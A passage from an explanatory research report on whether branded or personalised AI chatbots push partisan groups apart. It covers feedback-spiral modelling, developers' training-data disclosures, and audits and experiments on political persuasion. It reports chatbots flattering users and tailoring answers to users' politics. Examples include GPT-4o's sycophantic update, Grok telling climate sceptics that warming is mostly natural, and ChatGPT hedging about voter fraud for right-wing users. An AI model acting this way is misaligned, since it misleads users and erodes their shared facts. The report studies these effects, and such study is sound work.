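When *z* is small, tanh(*αz*) is almost equal to *αz*. Each round then multiplies *z* by 1 + *η*(0.4*α* − 1) − *λ*, and the difference between the chatbots grows only if this factor is greater than 1. That requires

*α* > (1 + *λ*/*η*) / 0.4.

With *η* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.01, the threshold is 3. Increasing *λ* to 0.05, the value Törnberg and colleagues used to test strong regularisation, raises the threshold to 5.

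| Sensitivity to political fit (*α*) | Growth factor per round, *λ* = 0.01 | Growth factor per round, *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The choice experiment implied values of *α* from about 1 to 4. Only the highest of the four estimates, 4.03, is above the threshold of 3, and none reaches 5. The highest estimate comes from the paid task and assumes that people were responding to very small political differences between the chatbots. Törnberg and colleagues' full simulation also produced growth for some plausible values but not others, and their main setting of *α* = 4 is near the top of the range.

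The threshold also depends on how strongly each update changes the chatbot. The researchers estimated *η* at 0.017 to 0.019 from their lighter training. With *λ* still at 0.01, this puts the threshold between 3.8 and 4, barely below the highest estimate of *α*. These estimates of *η* are rough because they treat a difference in the party scores of survey answers as an equal distance on the scale from −1 to 1.

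Growth above the threshold can be slow. At *α* = 4 and *λ* = 0.01, the difference grows by about 2% per round and takes 35 rounds to double. A round has no fixed length. If each round were a major update like the five that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in about a year, doubling would take about seven years. Growth eventually stops when the chatbots are at about ±0.26 and nearly 90% of each one's audience comes from its own side. The 90/10 split in the fine-tuning experiment therefore better represents a possible end point of the spiral than its beginning.

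Suppose people chose by brand and ignored the answers, so the party gap stayed at 19.9 points whatever the chatbots did. In the two-chatbot version, this sorting would still push the chatbots apart, but only to about ±0.07. That small difference would last without growing further, because the chatbots' changing answers would attract nobody new.

### Real feedback compared with synthetic feedback

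The synthetic audiences were much more uniform than real ones. Every synthetic Democrat ranked the options by what was most popular among Democrats, so a Democrat who opposes abortion or a Republican who favours gun control never gave feedback. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately made the signal strong in this way.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives tended to rate the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, but people on the same side often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

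The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings. The versions trained on liberals' ratings improved in emotional awareness by 5 percentage points more than those trained on conservatives'. Feedback from real political groups can therefore push models apart, which supports the basic idea of the spiral. But the difference was modest, and it had more to do with the manner of the answers than with their position on a policy.

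Most feedback in ordinary use has little to do with politics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to pairs of unnamed models about any subject they liked and pick the better one. On average, a model's rank among the 28 tested differed by 1.5 places between a political group and the whole sample, and by 2.8 places between an age group and the whole sample. If Democrats and Republicans mostly like the same answers to everyday questions, most of their feedback will push competing chatbots in much the same direction. By contrast, every training question in Törnberg and colleagues' experiment was one that divides the parties.

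The models are another limitation. The largest had 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. GPT-OSS moved more than the smaller Mistral, so size alone did not determine the effect. Commercial developers also train for accuracy, safety and skill at many tasks, any of which could counteract a partisan signal or, less probably, strengthen it.

The experiment also does not show that feedback would make chatbots disagree about facts. The survey questions mostly ask about attitudes, and a model that gives a more Republican answer about the proper size of government may still give the same figure for the budget deficit. Preference feedback could also affect factual answers, since people may give low ratings to accurate answers they dislike, but testing this would require questions with known answers.

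The last step, from different answers to different choices, is untested and has the least support. An average shift of a few points in party score, spread over many questions, might be too small to notice in conversation. Users could also miss it because they seldom see how a rival chatbot would have answered.

### What companies disclose about user feedback

User feedback has already changed a chatbot in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company began releasing on 24 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users soon found that the model flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept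 this behaviour in check, and that user feedback probably made things worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI did not catch the model's flattery before release, partly because the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. After two days of monitoring, the company changed the system prompt and then restored the earlier model. The episode shows that user feedback can visibly alter a mainstream chatbot within a single update. Because people of every party can enjoy flattery, the feedback pushed the model towards agreeing with each user, not towards one political side. OpenAI reversed the change within days, but a slow partisan drift would be harder to spot.

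OpenAI's use of the button went beyond that update. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it used such signals to teach its models how to apply its principles.

More recent evidence comes from the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must state whether they trained a model on users' interactions with their products. Three of the leading American developers have said that they did, or may have done:

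| Developer and model | What it says about users' data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | It may train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unless users opt out |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | It may train on conversations with Grok, subject to opt-outs, and also uses posts from X |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | It may train on chats if users press a feedback button or otherwise allow it |

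OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not explain how the company uses ratings or how much they count. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores, but does not say who supplied the preferences. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* says that Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in September 2025 and may still use answers that people rate or report after opting out.

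SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) comes closest to describing the conditions for a spiral. The company trains the model on data from Grok's users and on posts from the network many of them use, and says it continues to refine the model on new data. But the document also lists data from employees and "tutors", who follow the company's instructions. The only new data it names for version 4.6 came from people using Cursor, a tool for writing software, which is an unlikely source of partisan opinions.

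Other developers disclose less. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about its sources for Gemini 3 Pro. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which reviewed the summaries available in early August, gave most of them a C for transparency and a C− or D for usefulness. Outsiders can therefore tell that several companies train on material from users, but not whether political feedback measurably affects the result.

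The size of a chatbot's audience also matters. ChatGPT's American users come from both parties, so their feedback should be fairly mixed even if OpenAI makes no effort to balance it. Feedback from users abroad further reduces the influence of American partisanship. A spiral would more plausibly begin with a chatbot that has a smaller and more one-sided audience, such as Grok or Arya. The spiral could move that chatbot away from the rest without splitting the market in two.

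### Owners' decisions as a rival explanation

Chatbots can also diverge without audience feedback, because an owner can order a change. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes how a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. After Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning", Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

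Comparisons of current models fit the idea that Grok is a special case. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, though its answers varied so much that its average was not statistically different from zero. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 Swedish political proposals, and Grok's pattern of support was again the least like the others'. For example, Grok leaned against introducing a third legal gender, while the other five on average supported it.

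Mainstream chatbots remain close together, which suggests that feedback is not already driving all chatbots apart. The spiral is still possible, because a comparison at one moment cannot show which way the models are moving, and feedback would do little to separate mainstream chatbots whose audiences overlap. Grok has both an audience that leans Republican in the United States and an owner who intervenes, so its position alone is not enough to determine which is the cause.

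The effects of system prompts are more informative. In The New York Times's 2025 test, the version of Grok without xAI's political instructions answered much like ChatGPT and Gemini. If feedback from Republican users had already shifted the model, that version should have leaned right too. The speed of the changes also suggests that xAI caused them, since user ratings could hardly have retrained Grok so quickly. Fortune reported on 8 July that Grok, shortly after receiving new instructions, had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

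Later versions of a chatbot may have changed for reasons other than user feedback. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same scripted conversations. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question. In July, Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal, and its stance on abortion had changed considerably. The audit could not determine whether users, hired tutors, new training data or a decision by the owner caused these changes.

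The two causes can also work together. Törnberg and colleagues note that companies have an incentive to cater to their existing users. An owner who sees that most paying customers are conservative might order more conservative answers, even if no ratings enter the training data. Pooling the feedback would not prevent that. To separate the causes, a developer could train two versions of its next model, one with its users' feedback and one without, and give both the same instructions. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, and they cannot always repeat their own tests, because some models, such as Grok 3, are no longer available to query.

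## How one chatbot answers users of different politics differently

Even if all Americans used the same chatbot, liberals and conservatives might get different answers. A chatbot can adjust its answers to the views a user expresses in the conversation, or to information stored from earlier ones. The adjustment is often large in tests with simulated users who make their politics obvious, but it was only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale in an audit of real people's ChatGPT accounts.

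### Cues in a conversation and memory between conversations

A chatbot's answer depends on everything the user has typed so far in the conversation, so if someone complains about gun control and then asks about abortion, the complaint can affect the answer. Training on people's preferences between answers tends to reward agreement, which can make the model favour the user's side, a tendency called sycophancy. The effect ends when the user opens a new chat, unless the chatbot has saved information from an earlier one.

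Users can reveal their politics by describing themselves or by giving an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two separately. They gave 13 models short news items about political dilemmas and added a profile of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A model whose answers shifted a lot with opinions did not necessarily shift a lot with profiles. When a user supplied both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

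A chatbot with memory saves notes about the user and adds them to the text it uses to generate answers in later conversations. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked.

ChatGPT saves users' political opinions to its memory unevenly. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, opened new ChatGPT accounts and typed in simple statements of opinion. ChatGPT saved nothing, even after ten repetitions. When they discussed abortion with it and gave reasons, it saved a summary of the pro-choice views they had expressed after eight messages. It then saved the same account's support for diversity programmes and gun control after one sentence each. On the account with Republican views, it saved nothing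 after 11 messages in favour of gun rights.

The stored opinions affected answers on other subjects. The Republican account's answers used the words "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democratic account's used "democracy" and "global". Three accounts and eight questions are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the results show how a remark about abortion could influence a later answer about something else.

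### Real ChatGPT accounts before the midterms

CITP measured the effect of memory in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users between 31 October and 3 November 2026. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions to ChatGPT through each participant's account. The questions included how tariffs had affected the country and whom to vote for if the user cared most about the cost of living. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT.

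Because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, the extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. A difference between the two settings could be attributed to memory only if it was larger than the usual difference between two answers under the same setting. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers had used memory, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

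Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than expected by chance, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or about 0.08 points based on CITP's figures. If the shift was the same size for both parties, turning memory on would move a Democrat's and a Republican's answers less than 0.2 points further apart, which few people would notice in a single answer.

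An average this small can still include some large shifts. If one answer in 30 moved by three points and the rest stayed the same, the average shift would be 0.1 points. An Ohio Republican whose main concern was the price of medicines received an answer that leaned Democratic (−1.5) without memory but was neutral (0) with it. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received a neutral answer (0) without memory and one that recommended the Democratic candidate (−3) with it. Only two of the 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation, both with memory on.

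CITP calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The audit may also understate personalisation, since switching memory off does not hide all information about the user. All users sent questions worded by the researchers, so the questions did not reveal the user's party. The audit therefore measured the effect of memory, but not sycophancy towards users who argue a political case.

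### Six models and users with scripted opinions

Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, following a preregistered plan. The simulated users were identical except for their opinions. In the abortion conversations, users' views ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and each user explained their view over several messages without naming a party. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

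Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as declining to take a position if it set out both sides but endorsed neither side nor a compromise.

| Model | Answers that declined to take a position | Answers that took a position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Group averages ranged from 8.4 down to 4.8 for strong conservatives |
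| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average, and mostly given to strong conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | About 4 for strong liberals and close to 0 for strong conservatives |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Liberal for everyone except strong conservatives, whose average was close to 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Liberal for everyone, with group averages from 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

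GPT almost always answered, and it adjusted its answers to the user. Its answers to strong conservatives averaged 4.8, but they included liberal, neutral and conservative positions. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else, so it treated users unequally mainly in whether it took a position. Gemma, an openly available model from Google, declined all 900 times.

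Grok adjusted its answers to suit conservatives but gave liberals centrist or mildly restrictive answers. It was also the only model whose answers about gun control, a subject the user had not yet raised, followed the user's views on abortion.

The figures for models that usually declined to take a position are based on few answers. Only 122 of Grok's answers took a position, for example. As a deliberately harsh check, Timoneda gave every refusal whichever extreme score would most weaken the pattern, and on abortion the pattern remained only for GPT.

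Any refusal to answer the direct question also came after DeepSeek had already replied to four statements of opinion. Its replies to the last statement averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. A user could feel that the chatbot agreed with them even if it later declined to take a side.

All six models readily adapted their answers when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Since they can adapt, their restraint on abortion probably results from training or rules that treat political subjects differently.

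Answers about established facts were much more stable. On a scale where 10 meant full agreement with the scientific consensus on climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral scored above 9.8 with both strong sceptics and strong believers. Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.8 for strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, Grok called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. All six models condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

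The pattern can change when a developer updates a model. In the February 2026 conversations where Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it adjusted to users on both sides, with answers averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3's averages for strong liberals had fallen to between 3.9 and 4.7, while strong conservatives still got answers close to their own view, averaging 0.8. If refusals count as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.1 to 4.7, so an ordinary bias score would have missed the change. The February conversations were not part of the registered plan.

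### Simulated users who try to win an argument

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to improvise the user's side of arguments with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The model played five political characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in three tones of voice. The characters never stated their ideology. According to the study's abstract, the chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

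That range depends on how the conversations ended. The simulated user had instructions to persuade the chatbot and to finish with one codeword if it succeeded or another if the case seemed hopeless, so "agreement" meant that the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. Some of its positions were also easy to accept. The mainstream conservative position was that elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, and the mainstream liberal one was that medical professionals and regulators should judge vaccine safety. A chatbot could endorse either without flattering the user.

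The news sources that the chatbots recommended are clearer evidence of tailoring. Of the outlets Grok recommended, 95% of those that the ratings company AllSides places on the right went to the two conservative characters, and 81% of those on the left went to the two liberal ones. Two people who ask the same chatbot where to read the news could therefore get different sources, even if it never tells either of them anything false.

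After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbots factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to the liberal and centrist characters more than 85% of the time, but only about 60–70% of the time to the right-wing populist. Many of the other answers to conservatives mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that there was no evidence. ChatGPT almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, whatever the user's politics. It seems to have hedged more where a qualified answer would not look like medical misinformation.

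Bisbee and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They scored users and ChatGPT from −1 to +1 on their use of partisan terms, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant", and left out requests for one-sided writing. For each one-point increase in the user's score, ChatGPT's rose by 0.32. Sycophancy may not explain all of the increase, because people who choose different words may also ask different questions, and ChatGPT may repeat a phrase just because it appears in the question. Still, the result suggests that ChatGPT adjusts to users to some extent outside staged debates.

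### Declared politics in Brazil

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in Portuguese-speaking Brazil. Three AI models drafted pairs of opposing statements on subjects such as welfare, security and the environment. The researchers selected 56 pairs that a panel of other models had unanimously sorted into left and right, and asked 21 models how strongly they agreed with each statement. A system prompt described the user as left-wing or right-wing, or gave no political information. The study collected 47,376 responses.

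Without information about the user, 20 models leaned left and one version of Grok leaned right. All 21 moved towards the user's side when the prompt stated it, and most crossed from the left of the scale to the right for a right-wing user. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models when the prompt gave no political information, so the user's stated politics could affect the answers more than the choice of model.

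The models' answers shifted most on the economy and security and least on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. Larger models did not consistently shift more or less than smaller ones. The results suggest that this adjustment is not limited to American politics, though Brazil, like the United States, is highly polarised.

*Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that the answers were factually correct but left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view. The experiment offers little support for this, because the models only rated their agreement with statements and didn't write explanations that could include or omit facts.

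### Why real accounts show smaller effects

Simulated users give a model much clearer political cues than most real users do. They argue one side consistently and state their opinions just before asking the question. A real account may contain hundreds of conversations about recipes, homework and spreadsheets, with a few political remarks among them. According to figures cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), about 5.75% of conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

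Real people also hold mixed views. A Republican who supports legal abortion could look like a Democrat to ChatGPT if they had discussed only that subject with it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested models with two weeks of conversations from 38 people. With this context, the models mirrored a person's viewpoint more, but only when they could infer it accurately. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in general agreement, so a chatbot could become more flattering without becoming more partisan.

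Bisbee and colleagues accept that their characters express their politics more clearly than most users would, and they treat their estimates as an upper limit. The Brazilian test stated the user's side in the system prompt, which is an even clearer cue. Some models may have taken this as an instruction to answer from that side. Bias tests in which the questioner claims a party affiliation have the same problem.

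The studies differ in other ways too. CITP asked about candidates and current events and let ChatGPT write freely, while the Brazilian models had to choose a level of agreement. Bisbee and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older model. The strength of the political cues therefore can't explain the whole gap between the large and small effects. To isolate the effect of the cues, researchers would have to ask the same version of ChatGPT the same questions in real accounts and in accounts with invented political histories.

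### Why API results may not hold in the app

Most of these experiments used the models through an API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the APIs and consumer apps of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with memory off. One test described a personal conflict from two opposing points of view and checked whether the chatbot sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. For the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was 19 points.

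Adding an approximate copy of the app's system prompt to the API requests barely reduced the average gap in accuracy across all the tests, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The apps may also route requests to a different version of the model or process its answers in ways that outsiders can't see.

Researchers also cannot assume that apps are always more sycophantic than APIs. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations with ChatGPT about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience. GPT-4o flattered the user, reinforced a delusion or otherwise behaved badly nearly twice as often through the API as in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

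Timoneda accessed GPT, Claude and Grok through their APIs, so the results may not match the consumer apps. They are better evidence that models can treat users differently than of how often this happens in ordinary use. CITP's smaller study is more informative about ordinary use of ChatGPT, but it provides no evidence about Claude or Grok.

### Personalisation compared with the choice of chatbot

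Timoneda's results allow a rough comparison of the effects of the user's politics and the chatbot's brand. GPT's average answers on abortion differed by up to 3.6 points between political groups. For strong conservatives, the average was 4.8 with GPT and about 0.1 with Grok, a difference of 4.7 points. A liberal using GPT and a strong conservative using Grok could get answers more than eight points apart, because the two effects can combine. However, Grok usually declined to answer, so such large differences would not occur in most conversations.

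On climate change, the choice of chatbot mattered more than the user's views. GPT gave sceptics and believers the same facts, while Grok sometimes told sceptics that the warming was mostly natural. In the Brazilian study, by contrast, declaring a political side often changed the answers more than choosing a different model.

On present evidence, chatbot brands probably differ from each other more than memory makes ChatGPT's answers differ between users. When Convovo demanded a choice, GPT and Grok recommended the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten, whereas memory moved ChatGPT's answers by about a tenth of a point. The two studies used different measures, and Convovo tested an unusual prompt, so the comparison is only a rough judgement of size. Personalisation may still affect more people, because 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and only 8% use Grok.

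Personalisation is harder to see than differences between chatbots. Anyone can put the same question to ChatGPT and Grok and compare the answers. To find out whether ChatGPT answers users differently, people have to ask each question from separate accounts, enough times to rule out chance. Users have little reason to try this, because the product has the same name and appearance for everyone. A person who gets a refusal from Claude won't know whether someone with different politics got an answer to the same question.

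When one chatbot answers users of different politics differently, it is harder to tell whether branded chatbots are the reason people believe different things. Suppose a survey found that Republicans and Democrats who use AI had learned different things about an election. They might have used different chatbots, or they might have got different answers from the same one. Researchers would need to compare Republicans and Democrats who used the same chatbot, and do this for each chatbot, before attributing the gap to the choice of brand.

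### Whether personalisation discourages switching

Personalisation could weaken the demand for branded chatbots. A conservative who gets agreeable answers from ChatGPT has less reason to try Grok or Arya. CJR quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should take a middle stance by default but that users should be able to "push it pretty far", towards either "super woke" or conservative answers.

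People seem to like agreeable chatbots. CJR cites a study in *Science* in which participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users trusted sycophantic chatbots more and preferred them. Neither finding shows that people stayed with a chatbot because it matched their politics. In Stray and colleagues' study, most people liked balanced answers only slightly less than ones written for their own side, so political agreement may add little to a chatbot's appeal.

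Personalisation would also do little to keep people who object to a company's owner or its government contracts. Some might leave because they discovered that the chatbot told their opponents something different.

If personalisation kept conservatives and liberals on the same chatbot, its developer would keep getting feedback from both, which should slow the spiral that Törnberg and colleagues describe. But the chatbot could still give the two groups different accounts of the same events. Its users could then come to share fewer facts even while market-share figures showed little political sorting.

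## How slanted chatbots affect what users believe

Experiments suggest that many people believe the slanted answers they get from branded or personalised chatbots, at least for a while. A conversation of a few minutes tends to move opinions slightly towards the chatbot's slant, and people who ask a chatbot to check a headline usually accept its answer, even when it is wrong. Most of these experiments measured beliefs straight after the conversation. When researchers checked again weeks later, the changes had often faded.

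### Opinions after a few minutes of conversation

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants had to send at least three messages and typically sent about five. In one task they learned about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. In the other they played a mayor dividing money among four services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model.

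People who talked to a model slanted toward the other side changed their budgets the most. The table gives the average change in percentage points of the budget.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these shifts except the last were large enough to rule out chance.

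The policy task gave a similar result. For members of both parties, the odds of shifting to the right on policies that liberals usually support were about four times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one.

Branded chatbots will mostly have users who already agree with them, so the results for people who shared the model's slant matter more here. Democrats who talked to the liberal model became less favourable to conservative policies, and Republicans who talked to the conservative model became less favourable to liberal ones. Neither group became more favourable to its own side's policies than people who had used the neutral model. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans already supported the conservative policies so strongly that their support could hardly rise. The neutral model also moved people to the left on the liberal policies.

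The models used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, but emphasised different themes. The conservative model focused on safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one on fairness and the vulnerable. About 54% of those who talked to a slanted model recognised that it was biased, but their views shifted about as much as the views of those who did not. That result is tentative because the sample was small and the researchers could not randomise who noticed the bias.

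Hidden instructions may produce a stronger slant than most users encounter. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead used the leanings that models already had. The researchers had compared the models with American voters, and they chose as chatbots the ones that took extreme positions on particular topics.

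In an experiment, 1,500 participants each answered four policy questions, and a chat box was randomly included or left out for each question. Participants requested information in two-thirds of their messages and asked for the chatbot's own position in only 3.5%. They were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the chatbot when they had the chat box. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on police. It was no weaker among people who followed politics closely or had more experience with chatbots, although the researchers had expected both to matter.

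People with a chatbot spent a median of 225 seconds on a question, and people without one spent 16, so some of the shift may have come from reading and thinking about the subject for longer rather than from the model's slant. A third group that spent the same time with a neutral source would have separated the two effects.

Aldahoul and colleagues describe the effect they found as comparable to or larger than that of presidential campaign adverts. Chatbots meant to persuade can also have a larger effect than adverts. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris talked to likely Trump voters for about six minutes. The voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

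Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people found chatbots that supplied many facts more persuasive than those that told good stories. The fact-heavy chatbots were also prone to falsehoods, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. For shared facts, this is the most troubling detail in the research.

### Accurate text with a slant

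A chatbot can move opinions without saying anything false. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had either left at its default or told to write from a liberal or a conservative perspective. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

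| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 |

The default summaries moved readers a tenth of a point to the left of Wikipedia's readers, although nobody had asked GPT-4o for a liberal account. On these averages, someone who read the conservative version instead of the default would end up about a fifth of a point further right, a small difference on a scale that spans four points.

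The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about 0.2 points each. The conservative summaries clearly affected only conservatives, moving them 0.17 points further right. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own lean and produced less effective text. A conservative chatbot that wrote like this would persuade few liberals or moderates, but it could widen the gap between its users and everyone else.

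The study covers only two events and one model, so it offers limited evidence about chatbots in general. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this because each participant read the summaries only once.

### Partisan chatbots as fact-checkers

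Experiments on factual beliefs are more relevant to shared facts than experiments on opinions. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. The left bot searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right bot searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also instructed each bot to reflect its side's principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets but no "liberal" or "conservative" label.

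The two experiments had 705 participants in total. Everyone rated their trust in each of eight political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after asking a bot about it. People used both bots in random order in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
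| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People mostly followed a bot's verdict on a headline whether or not they shared its politics. When a bot correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much among people who opposed the bot's politics as among those who shared them. Politics had a small effect on true headlines in the first experiment. When a headline favoured the other party, people's trust in it rose less if the bot confirming it also seemed to support that party.

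The results only partly support the fear of fragmentation. If conservatives and liberals sorted themselves between these two bots, both groups would end up with more accurate beliefs, because both bots judged most headlines correctly. The groups' beliefs about what had happened would also move closer together, so using a politically slanted chatbot need not give people a separate set of facts.

But the bots' wrong verdicts also swayed people. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a bot correctly called it true. Based on the first experiment's averages, a bot would have to be right about slightly more than half of true headlines to avoid reducing trust in them overall. This rough calculation leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts and assumes that users would not learn to distrust a bot that was often wrong.

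The bots in He and colleagues' experiment were well above that level, partly because the researchers told them to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The left bot was right about 88–91% of true headlines and the right bot about 80–86%. A company that tells its chatbot to distrust such sites gives up that safeguard. The results are therefore reassuring about partisan chatbots that check their facts, but they give reason to worry about ones like Gab's Arya, whose instructions have included false claims.

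Users in the second experiment also sorted themselves by politics far more than studies of real chatbots have found. Given the choice, 88.8% of liberals and three-quarters of moderates chose the left bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right one. Liberals were 53 percentage points more likely than conservatives to choose the left bot, whereas the widest party gap in the experiment with four commercial systems was 19.9 points. Much of the difference is probably due to the menu, which listed partisan news outlets and offered no neutral alternative. The result suggests that people might sort themselves much more sharply if chatbots advertised their sources.

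### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

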